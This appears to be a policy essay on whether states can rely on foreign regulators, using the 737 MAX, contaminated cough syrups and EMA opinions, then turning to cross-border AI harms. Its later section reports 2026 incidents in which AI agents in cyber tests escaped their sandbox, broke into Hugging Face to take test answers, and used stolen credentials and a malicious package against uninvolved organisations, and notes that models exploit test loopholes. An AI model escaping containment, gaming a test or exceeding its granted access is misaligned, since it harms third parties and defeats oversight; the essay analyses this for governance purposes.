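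The second crash came within three months. The committee thought the assumption about pilots was far too optimistic, given how long Boeing's test pilot had taken to respond. If the estimate was the problem, the FAA misjudged the risk rather than lacked a motive to act on it, and it might have made the same decision even if every MAX had been flying in the United States.

In November 2016, more than 520 members of Boeing's certification unit answered an internal survey, and 39 per cent of the respondents who acted on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee's earlier summary, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020), accused FAA managers of rejecting their own experts' safety concerns at Boeing's behest. Democratic staff wrote the committee's findings and called the FAA's relationship with Boeing regulatory capture, meaning that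 the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The joint reviewers used more cautious language but also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing certification work.

If the committee is right, the exposure argument fails because the danger to the American public had too little influence on the people making decisions. Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA still worked for Boeing, and their managers had schedules to meet, which would have been true even if a larger share of the fleet had been American.

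These explanations overlap, since a government's incentives also affect how much it spends on regulation. If the United States had expected to bear more of the harm, Congress might have paid for more than 24 engineers to oversee Boeing. We can't tell from the crashes how much difference that would have made. But a foreign regulator that looked only at American exposure would have learned nothing about the number of engineers or the work they had delegated to Boeing, and the joint reviewers' findings suggest that both mattered.

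### Who grounded the aircraft first?

Other countries kept relying on the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots which procedure to use if the stabiliser moved by itself but did not mention MCAS. EASA adopted the directive the same day.

After the first crash, China's regulator asked the FAA and Boeing about the software. Its deputy director, Li Jian, said their answers were unsatisfactory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety*. On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, while the FAA continued to defend it. EASA suspended the aircraft's flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines, on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

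China and others grounded the aircraft until they knew more, but the FAA kept it flying and says it was waiting for evidence that the two crashes had a common cause. It received more detailed satellite tracking data on 11 March and analysed it until the early hours of 13 March. Later that day, wreckage indicated that the crashed aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could activate. European officials had acted a day earlier, partly because of satellite data suggesting that the flights were similar.

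The order in which countries grounded the MAX partly fits their national interests. China had 13 of the 59 operators on the FAA's list and was developing a competitor to the MAX, so it had many passengers at risk and less reason to protect Boeing's sales. The United States, which had the most to lose commercially, acted last. Boeing's chief executive had defended the aircraft in a call to President Trump the day before. But Australia and Singapore also acted before the FAA, and neither was building a competing airliner. Canada, which had lost 18 citizens in the second crash, waited almost as long as the United States, and its transport minister denied that the Americans had applied pressure.

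Foreign regulators were newly willing to act before the FAA did. In 2013, when another Boeing jet, the 787, was grounded over battery problems, they had largely followed the FAA's lead.

### How EASA withdrew its trust and restored it

EASA did its own review of the MAX before approving it in 2017. It concentrated on what the FAA and Boeing had presented as new, including the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. Nobody had adequately drawn its attention to MCAS as new or critical, so it missed the same danger as the FAA. Brazil's regulator did better on pilot training. According to the Los Angeles Times, it required extra training for the aircraft's software, although an FAA report had found this unnecessary.

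After the grounding, EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests, audited Boeing and a supplier, and looked well beyond MCAS for similar weaknesses. In the simulator, its pilots found that one emergency procedure gave crews too much to do at once, and some test results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also found that a fault in a single bundle of wires could send the stabiliser out of control, a danger that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

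EASA then set its own conditions. It prohibited the MAX from using a kind of high-precision navigation that Boeing had not tested adequately with failed sensors, and it got Boeing to commit to making the sensor readings more reliable in the long term. Even this review was not entirely independent, because the pandemic limited EASA's access to Boeing's simulator, so it relied partly on other regulators' tests for one type of failure. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021.

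EASA also changed how it would treat future American aircraft. Under its agreement with the FAA, it had been reviewing FAA-approved designs less and less. AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* reports that Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped this trend and would do more independent assessment. The change also applied to products from Canada and Brazil, even though their regulators had not done the original certification of the MAX.

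Trust in Boeing's factories was strained in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight and investigators suspected missing bolts. EASA could examine new designs more closely, but it had few ways to increase its monitoring of how Boeing built existing ones. According to BusinessLIVE's *EU regulator raises fresh concern over Boeing safety approvals*, if EASA lost confidence in the FAA's checks, it could call for consultations and, if those failed, suspend recognition after 30 days. Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting director, said he would be prepared to do so. Speaking for himself, he said "more fatal accidents in the future" would push the agency that far.

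By March 2026, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, had told Reuters journalists Hepher and Plucinska that "we are trusting the FAA to do the right things". He said he had no indication that the FAA was neglecting its work or that Boeing was responding badly. He may have been speaking diplomatically, but the reasons he gave concerned how the FAA and Boeing were behaving, and he did not cite the number of Americans who fly on Boeing aircraft.

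### Why other countries could act

China and the EU could ground the MAX without American permission, because each could stop its own airlines from flying it and close its airspace to MAXs flown by foreign airlines. A ban removed the danger from a country's own airspace almost immediately, but its citizens could still board a MAX elsewhere until other countries acted. The bans also gave Boeing a strong reason to cooperate, because it could not expect to sell the aircraft in Europe until EASA was satisfied.

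Regulators could also examine the evidence for themselves. Searchers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder from the seabed within days, and Indonesian investigators read it with help from specialists from Australia, Singapore and the United States. American officials had wanted to analyse Ethiopia's recorders, but Ethiopia sent them to France and invited EASA to join the investigation. When Boeing proposed changes to MCAS, all the regulators reviewed the same company data and reached their own findings.

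The joint reviewers spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents and could question people from both Boeing and the FAA, which makes their review a possible model for reviews of AI. But American export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some information from them.

An airline or inspector could also check whether a particular aircraft had been repaired and tested. Before each aircraft returned to service, EASA required a specific version of the flight software, new wiring, a sensor test and a flight without passengers.

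Foreign regulators had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash too, and they knew within days that a false sensor reading could push the nose down. But they had little reason to doubt the FAA's judgement that pilots could handle the problem, and most let the aircraft keep flying until the second crash.

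## Who is harmed when a medicine is wrongly approved?

Americans flew on the same 737 MAX aircraft as everyone else, so it is hard to tell from that case how much a regulator's care depends on its own citizens' exposure and how much on other reasons. Medicines allow a closer comparison. Patients in the approving state take most of them, but companies make some solely for export, and European experts assess a few that hardly any Europeans will take. If exposure keeps regulators careful, we would expect them to take less care over medicines for foreigners than over medicines for use at home.

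### A painkiller that Americans took

The American company Merck sold rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck sold it in more than 80 countries. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The toll abroad is much less certain. Merck estimated that about 20 million Americans had taken the drug, and the cardiologist Eric Topol, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004, put the worldwide figure at more than 80 million. If every patient had run the same risk, about a quarter of the victims would have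 been American, which is close to the American share of the 737 MAX fleet. The share could be much higher if Americans took the drug for longer or at higher doses than patients elsewhere.

The FDA had an early warning in 2000, when Merck published a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and so made rofecoxib look dangerous by comparison. The FDA did not add the heart attack findings to the drug's label until April 2002. Graham told the US Senate in 2004 that the office that approved a drug also decided what to do about dangers that emerged later, and so had reason to resist the idea that it had made a mistake.

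A well-funded regulator therefore misjudged the danger for years, even though millions of its own citizens were at risk. This is consistent with the exposure argument, which is only that such a regulator takes more care than it would if all the patients were foreign.

### Syrups for export only

In July 2022 a kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital warned the health ministry about a cluster of kidney failure in young children. By the end of September the ministry had counted 78 suspected cases and 66 deaths, according to *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023). Three-quarters of the children were under two. The ministry and WHO tested 23 samples of medicine and found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, both toxic industrial solvents, in four syrups from the Indian company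 Maiden Pharmaceuticals. All four had entered the country on 21 June, shortly before the first children fell ill.

Diethylene glycol is an ingredient of antifreeze and brake fluid. Manufacturers sometimes use it in syrups because it costs less than the glycerin or propylene glycol that belongs there. The body turns it into an acid that damages the kidneys. The exact number of deaths the syrups caused is uncertain. Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues (2026) report in *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* that a ministry assessment attributed 22 of the deaths directly to the syrups. Other deaths were probably related, but investigators lacked firm records of what those children had taken.

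India's government replied that none of this had put Indians at risk. Its statement, which The Fatu Network published, said that the state drug controller in Haryana had licensed Maiden to make the four syrups "for export only" and that Maiden had sent them only to The Gambia. DW's *India probes cough syrups linked to Gambia deaths* (2022) reports that the government added that importing countries usually test such products and satisfy themselves about the quality. On this account, all the deaths occurred outside the country that had licensed the syrups.

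The Indian public health activist Dinesh Thakur and lawyer Prashant Reddy disputed the government's account. According to Niazi (2022), in *Cough Medicine Deaths Highlight India's Problem With Sub-standard Medicine*, they said that Maiden was also authorised to sell the syrups in India. They objected to the government's suggestion that only Haryana was responsible, since the central regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), issues the certificates that importing countries ask for. One of Maiden's directors said the company sold nothing in India, so exposure there may have been negligible even if the syrups were authorised for sale.

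The Gambia could hardly have done the testing that India expected of it. Barrow and colleagues note that the country had only one reference laboratory, and Bastani and colleagues point out that poorer countries may lack the people and money to test imports.

Some other buyers did check. Michigan Public's *Whatever happened to the case of 66 child deaths* reports that Nepal sent inspectors to Indian factories and in December 2022 blacklisted 16 companies that it said fell short of WHO's manufacturing standards. Uzbekistan required tests on imported medicines, but its government accused another Indian company, Marion Biotech, of paying local officials $33,000 to skip them. It also said Marion's syrup killed 65 children. Marion denied the charges.

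### Were Indian children any safer?

Indian children had little more protection than Gambian children, even though India's handling of Maiden seems to fit the exposure argument. Regulators had warned the company four times in 2022 about substandard products, and it could still ship syrup to The Gambia without a government test. In India, twelve children died in the Jammu region in 2019 after taking a cough syrup that reportedly contained the same solvent. Niazi reports that regulators suspended the licence of its manufacturer, Digital Vision, and then restored it before the investigation was finished.

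Bastani and colleagues describe the Gambian outbreak as one of the first on record in which the contaminated medicine was imported. In earlier outbreaks in Panama, Nigeria, India and Haiti, manufacturers in the country where people died had made the finished medicine. Regulators in those countries failed to keep a well-known poison out of it, even though their own populations would be taking it.

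People's exposure to unsafe medicines may do more to change the law after a disaster than before one. Barrow and colleagues attribute 107 deaths in 1937 to an American medicine containing diethylene glycol. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

### What India did after the deaths abroad

Haryana's drug controller sent Maiden a formal notice on 7 October 2022 and stopped its production four days later, according to South First's *WHO impacted image of pharmaceutical products from India after Gambia death*. The central government was less willing to accept that the syrups had killed anyone. India's drug controller general said that December that a government laboratory had tested the syrups and found no contamination, The Quint reported. A Geneva laboratory commissioned by WHO had found contamination, according to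 The Wire's *WHO flags persisting regulatory gaps that put Indians at risk*. India's health minister suggested that the children had probably died because they already had diarrhoea.

Reddy thought money explained some of this reluctance. In an NPR interview republished by Michigan Public, he said that reports of contaminated drugs can hurt sales, which gives governments a financial reason to protect the companies. Under the approval rule, a self-interested government would have been lenient, because India received the profits from the exports and bore none of the physical harm.

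From 1 June 2023, India required companies to get a certificate from a designated laboratory before exporting any cough syrup (Taylor, 2023, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*). The government's *Test Requisition Form for Testing of Export Cough Syrup(s)* includes tests for both solvents. India did not require the same tests for syrups sold at home. The rule, applied only to physical harm, would not predict this policy. *Is India doing enough to clean up its pharma industry?* (Krishnan, 2023) reports that experts were already saying in June that the export requirement did not go far enough.

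India later narrowed the rule. A notice in The Gazette of India (2024) let companies skip the test if regulators in the United States, Britain, the EU or six other countries had approved the plant, or the relevant section of it, for any product. Syrup from such a plant could then be exported to any country without the test.

This exemption assumes that a plant works to one standard. But a single plant can follow strict manufacturing rules for American and European customers while using weaker quality control for medicines made for India and poorly regulated export markets (Abrol, John and Singh, 2026, *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India*).

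### Coldrif

In 2025 at least 24 children died in central India after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. Free Malaysia Today's *India to require all drugmakers to upgrade plants* (2025) reports that government tests found the syrup contained 48.6 per cent diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the legal limit. The syrups sent to The Gambia had contained at most 24.8 milligrams per millilitre, or about 2.5 per cent, so Coldrif was roughly twenty times as contaminated as the worst of them.

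Sresan sold its Coldrif syrup only in India, according to Ada Derana's *India flags testing lapses at pharma firms after cough syrups deaths* (2025). Two other companies' syrups also contained the solvent. CDSCO told WHO that none of the contaminated medicine had left the country (Eglovitch, *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India*, 2025).

By then export syrups faced stricter testing than domestic ones. Dawn's *WHO says India has much to do on toxic cough syrup* (2025) confirms that the export rule was still in force that October and that local sales had no equivalent, which WHO called a "regulatory gap". But Indian law required manufacturers to test every batch of ingredients and finished medicine themselves, wherever they sold it. After the deaths, CDSCO inspected some factories and found they had not done this testing.

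For more than two years, India gave foreign children an extra safeguard that it did not give its own, even though a mistake at home would harm only Indians. This counts against the exposure argument.

A defender of the argument could reply that India also had money at stake. Exports account for more than half the value of its pharmaceutical industry, so another poisoning abroad could have cost it a great deal, as the 737 MAX cost Boeing. But a country relying on India's approval would then be trusting India's concern for its sales rather than for its own patients. That concern helps a country only if India would miss its business or other customers would hear its complaints.

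Exports were also easier to test, because a company has to present its goods at the border, while domestic syrup travels from thousands of factories to shops that regulators rarely see. Until June 2026, shops in villages of fewer than 1,000 people could sell cough syrup without meeting all the usual licensing rules, according to *Govt tightens sale of cough syrups* (Singh, 2026).

The government had also acted on the danger at home, ordering every drugmaker in late 2023 to bring its factories up to WHO standards. Large companies had to finish by June 2024, but small ones, which warned that the cost would bankrupt them, got an extension to the end of 2025. Sresan had not upgraded its factory. Udaya Bhaskar, of a confederation representing Indian drug inspectors, said that the original deadline could have prevented the deaths. The government had delayed protecting its own citizens to spare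 small manufacturers the expense, and it could do so because both the savings and the danger were domestic.

Competence was a problem too. Abrol and colleagues report that, as the deaths mounted, India's health ministry said samples of Coldrif contained no toxic contaminants, and that Tamil Nadu then tested the syrup and found the solvent. The central government had made much the same mistake over The Gambia in 2022. Indifference towards foreigners can't explain the mistake over Coldrif, whose victims were Indian, though it might have seemed to explain the earlier denial.

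Authorities acted faster once the victims were Indian. Within weeks, police arrested Sresan's founder on suspicion of manslaughter and regulators revoked the company's licence. For the deaths abroad, Dawn found no record of anyone in India going to jail. The government also refused small manufacturers another long extension and, according to The Jakarta Post's *India orders drugmakers to meet global standards by January* (2025), told them to comply by January.

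That difference fits the exposure argument, but the 2019 deaths in Jammu do not. Goyal and Raju (2026), in *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, investigated Digital Vision, Maiden and Marion and concluded that none had faced consequences in India and that their businesses were unaffected, whatever regulators had ordered at the time. Digital Vision's alleged victims in Jammu were Indian children, yet the company fared no worse than the two exporters, Maiden and Marion.

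Abrol and colleagues' account of the industry suggests that patients' protection depended most on whether their own country's regulator would catch a bad medicine. Large companies made medicines for the United States and Europe in their own factories and gave small contractors much of the work for India and for poorly regulated countries abroad. Many of those contractors could not check their own products. In a 2017 WHO survey, only 120 of 288 manufacturing units had a testing laboratory. American and European patients were the best protected, even though they were foreigners, while Indian patients were in much the same position as Gambian ones.

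### Medicines that Europe assesses for other countries

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole EU and also gives opinions on medicines that companies intend to sell elsewhere. EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* describes the procedure for these opinions, EU-M4all, which began in 2004. EU-M4all covers vaccines and treatments for diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mainly for low- and middle-income countries.

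A company asks EMA whether its medicine is eligible. The committee that assesses medicines for Europeans then weighs the benefits and risks for the intended patients, helped by experts from WHO and from regulators in the countries concerned. EMA publishes the committee's opinion, but each country still decides for itself whether to allow the medicine to be sold, so this is a form of informal reliance.

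By 2020, regulators in 90 countries had relied on ten favourable opinions to grant 138 approvals, 75 of them in Africa. EMA's own count, which runs to a slightly later date, is 12 opinions and 142 approvals in 91 countries.

In 2015 the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on Mosquirix, a malaria vaccine for young children. Almost nobody catches malaria in Europe, so a mistake would have harmed African children and hardly any Europeans. WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use only in 2021, after pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi had looked into safety questions left open by the main trial.

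EMA says it holds these medicines to the same standards as medicines for Europe, and the procedure makes it awkward to do otherwise. The same committee assesses them, and the fee is the same unless EMA waives it. If a company applies for EU approval at the same time, the same lead assessors handle both applications. They would then have to apply two standards to the same active substance to be laxer with the medicine for use abroad, and do so in front of colleagues from WHO and the countries that would use it.

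The number of approvals measures how much other regulators trust EMA's opinions, and that trust could be mistaken. EU-M4all is also an easier test than it appears. In Beck and colleagues' model of bank supervision, a supervisor becomes lenient when its country keeps a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Europe bears little of the harm from a bad malaria vaccine, but it also gains little from a good one, beyond whatever its manufacturers earn in countries that cannot pay much. EMA therefore had no strong incentive to be either careful or lax. A better test would be a product that earned European companies large profits abroad but that no Europeans used.

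### A certificate that asks about the home market

An importing country with few experts can check a simpler sign of safety, which is whether the exporting country lets its own people take the medicine. WHO's certificate of a pharmaceutical product includes this question. In DIA Global Forum's *Special Section Part 2*, Samvel Azatyan calls the certificate scheme the first tool for regulatory reliance and says it was especially meant to help countries with limited capacity.

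A *Certificate of a Pharmaceutical Product*, such as one Germany prepared for a medicine bound for South Africa, records near the top whether the exporting country has licensed the product for its own market. It also records whether the product is actually on sale there. If the product is not licensed there, the country's regulator has to explain why. The reason may be that the law requires no licence, the company never applied for one, the application is still under review, or the regulator refused it.

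An importer can use the answers as a rough measure of exposure. A refusal is an obvious warning, and so is the fact that a company never sought permission to sell the medicine at home, unless it has a good explanation. WHO's notes to the form give several explanations. For example, the medicine may treat a tropical disease that the exporting country doesn't have, or the company may have changed the formula so that the medicine keeps in a hot climate.

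A ban on importing medicines that were not licensed in the exporting country would have kept out Maiden's syrups, if India described them correctly. It would also have kept out medicines that the EMA had carefully assessed for use abroad but that no company sold in Europe. The ban would not have stopped rofecoxib, because millions of Americans were taking it. Nor would it have stopped Coldrif if Sresan had tried to export it, because Sresan had held a manufacturing licence since 2011 and sold the syrup openly.

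The certificate's other assurance, about the plant, might have stopped Coldrif, because Sresan's factory did not meet WHO's manufacturing standards. But that assurance depends on the competence and honesty of the exporting country's inspectors, so an importer that doubts them has little reason to trust the certificate. CDSCO sources cited by Eglovitch said that Sresan had operated for more than a decade despite poor facilities and repeated violations.

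Even a sound regulator may not reassess a medicine before issuing a certificate for it. Swissmedic (2024), the Swiss regulator, says it converts companies' request forms into certificates largely automatically, so errors in a form can end up in the certificate. Skipping a second review is reasonable if the original assessment was good, but the certificate adds no new evidence about the medicine's safety.

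### Exposure, institutions and reputation

India and EMA each dealt with medicines for their own people and for foreigners, so we can compare how the same authorities behaved with and without their own people at risk. There is little sign that either took more care over medicines for its own people. India let poisoned syrup reach both groups and then tested exports more strictly. EMA used the same experts for both and, by its own account, the same standards. The two institutions differed from each other much more than either differed in how it treated home and foreign patients.

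Exposure may still matter. Europe built its system for assessing medicines to protect Europeans, largely because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies around 1960. African countries that rely on EU-M4all benefit from laws, experts and habits that Europe would probably not have developed if only foreigners had been in danger. Exposure may therefore explain why a country has a good regulator, but not how that regulator treats a particular product. If so, a country that relies on another's regulator should ask whether that regulator normally assesses products its own public uses, and whether it handles export products in the same way.

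But Indian patients were exposed too, and decades of deaths from the same solvent had not led to reliable testing. A government also needs money, trained inspectors and the will to enforce its rules when companies complain about the cost.

Concern for its reputation seems to have moved India to protect foreigners, but only after children had died and WHO had publicly identified the syrups. The syrups might easily have gone unidentified, because The Gambia did not routinely collect figures on kidney failure and a less alert doctor might have blamed the deaths on the season's infections and floods. A regulator's reputation is least at risk in the importing countries that are least able to find out what killed their patients, and those countries most need to rely on foreign approvals.

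The evidence is also skewed towards failures, because investigators don't look into uneventful approvals. India may license many safe medicines for export only. In 2016 CDSCO tested 47,012 samples of medicine on sale in India and found 1,011, or about 2 per cent, to be below standard. A similar survey of export-only medicines would test the exposure argument much better than a handful of disasters. If export-only medicines failed far more often, lack of exposure could be the reason, but companies that sell only to poorly regulated countries might also be worse manufacturers to begin with. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare export-only and domestic medicines from the same factories.

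## Where would the harm from a lax AI verdict fall?

A country that refuses a dangerous medicine or aircraft escapes most of the harm. Refusing an AI system would protect it about as well from some kinds of harm, but hardly at all from others.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they built them, and that the harm may also occur abroad. They add that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities or with companies that relocate to avoid strict rules. This concerns most countries because few build leading models. Nearly two-thirds of the notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China.

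Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A relying state also needs to know who would suffer and whether it could protect them by keeping the system out, which is the difference between exported harm and spillover harm.

| Kind of harm | Who suffers | Would refusing the system protect a country? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
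| Ordinary harm to users | Users and people affected by the system's mistakes | Mostly | Well documented |
| Misuse for cyber or biological attack | Whoever the attacker targets or an infection reaches | No | Real cyberattacks; mainly tests and expert judgement for biological attacks |
| Loss of human control | Potentially anyone | No | Escapes from tests, with limited damage |
| Openly released or stolen models | Any of these people, for as long as copies exist | Only against ordinary harm | Wide use of open models; severe harm mostly a forecast |

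An openly released or stolen model can cause any of the other harms. It has its own row because nobody can recall it once copies circulate.

### Ordinary harm to users

By late 2025 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. These systems sometimes invent facts, write faulty code or give misleading advice. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice about a drug dose is in much the same position as a patient harmed by a badly made drug, because both chose to use the product in a country that allowed it.

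The exposure argument applies to frontier AI about as well as to medicines. Americans use American models, so a US regulator that approved a faulty one would put its own public at risk. A relying state that doubted the verdict could block the service, allow it only for some purposes, or test the model itself.

Local testing would be useful even if the foreign regulator had done its job. Current models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, so a model could serve Americans well but mislead speakers of Amharic, much as a medicine can keep in one climate and spoil in another. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than a tenth. Where few people use a model, the local regulator will receive few complaints to check the foreign regulator's verdict against.

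Refusing a model doesn't fully protect a country, even from ordinary harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that states with fairly strong AI governance remain exposed through shared infrastructure and international supply chains. A country might ban a coding model, for example, and still buy foreign software containing a security flaw that the model introduced. It could refuse the software too, but only if it knew the supplier had used the model. The 737 MAX bans had a similar gap, since a country's citizens could still board the aircraft elsewhere.

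### Misuse for cyber or biological attack

When a regulator assesses the risk of misuse, it is largely judging whether the company's filters and monitoring will stop people from using the model to plan or carry out an attack. If the regulator is too lenient, an attacker in any country where the model is available can use it against a target in any other country.

A country that refused the model would stop only people within its own borders from using it, and perhaps not all of them. Attackers elsewhere could still use it against the country's hospitals and power companies over the internet. Capelouto (2026), in *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*, quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in the United States and China, who says "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". A ban would also take the model away from the people defending those institutions,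 and Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and government-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. OpenAI (2026) cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that recent models were increasingly able to sustain complex attacks with many steps over long periods.

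Smaller crimes already cross borders in the same way. A fraudster can use AI-generated voices or messages to deceive people in a country that has banned the tools. Such cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

A biological attack could do far more damage, but the evidence is weaker. A contagious disease released by an attacker could reach a country whatever that country had decided about the model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers' uncertainty does not show that a novice could succeed. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to judge how much of an obstacle these are.

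Misuse also makes it hard to estimate how much of the harm from an AI model would fall on the state that approved it. The attacker chooses the victim, so a list of the model's users is little help. With the 737 MAX, a foreign government could have counted the aircraft registered in the United States before the crashes and worked out roughly how much of the risk Americans bore.

### Loss of human control

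Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A system that could act over the internet and keep itself running on other people's computers could harm a country where it had no customers. If that country refused to approve the system, its computers would still be within the system's reach. The state that approved the system might suffer as badly as any other, but that would not help a country that had refused it.

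Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Even a regulator that cared a great deal about safety could therefore approve a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

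In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

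Other organisations were affected too. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents also used a customer's unsecured page at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, as a base for the main attack. That attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

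The incident led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One was a company whose website happened to share a name with the fictional target of an exercise. Claude obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

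In another case, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not targeted, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

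People could still stop the models, so none of this was loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It wrote in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one recognised this and carried on.

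Neither company describes a government approving the tests beforehand, so the incidents weren't the result of lax verdicts either. But the organisations harmed had not agreed to take part in the tests, and a government could not have protected them by keeping the models off its market.

Whether harm of this kind crosses a border is largely a matter of chance. Hugging Face is based in New York, so some of the known damage stayed in OpenAI's home country. But the agents attacked the company to find test answers, and they could have done the same if it had been in Paris. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers a clearer cross-border case, in which OpenAI's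 agents took over a wiki in Germany. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

### Openly released and stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A company that keeps the weights to itself can strengthen the safeguards for every user, or switch the model off. If the company publishes the weights, people can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

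A lax verdict on an open model is very hard to correct. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in more than 80 countries once the danger was clear, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. If a regulator found that an open model was dangerous, it could ban further distribution at home, but copies would remain in use around the world. Another country could forbid its hospitals and businesses to use the model, which would protect them from its ordinary mistakes but would not stop an attacker running a copy abroad.

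Many developers now choose open models, whose makers can't control how people use them. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use AI models, were open models built in China, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use.

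Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. If so, the most permissive country that can build a dangerous model decides for everyone else. A state that relies on the American verdict on an American model could have excellent reasons to trust it and still be in danger from a similar model that China had allowed a company to publish.

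Refusing to allow open release would also do harm, much of it abroad. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack, the safety restrictions on Anthropic's models blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model. Bengio and colleagues note that open models offer significant benefits, especially to people with few resources. Since foreigners would share in the benefits as well as the harm, a self-interested state would not necessarily be too lenient about open release. As in Beck and colleagues' model of bank supervision, its bias would depend on whether its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm.

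Theft could put a model into the same kind of circulation without any government or company deciding to release it. A regulator might have approved the model because of its strong safeguards, but a thief with the weights could remove them. A relying state would therefore need to know how well the company protects its weights, as well as how the model behaves. In the 2026 incidents described above, OpenAI's models moved through part of the company's research environment before they reached the internet. The incidents did not involve stolen weights, but that movement gives outsiders reason to ask how well the environment would withstand a thief.

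### Harm before there is anything to refuse

A country can refuse a product only if someone offers it, and developers often use models internally long before selling them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The models that attacked Hugging Face included a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and one of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, so foreign regulators had no application to reject for either.

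Testing medicines and aircraft can also hurt people, but mostly those taking part or nearby. An experimental medicine may injure the volunteers who take it, and a company normally needs local permission to run a trial abroad. A prototype aircraft may crash near its test site. An AI agent that gets onto the internet during a test can affect an organisation in another country within minutes, and that country's government may not know about the test.

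The European Union is now finding out how far its law applies to such cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. As MLex (2026) explains, the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer meant to keep contained.

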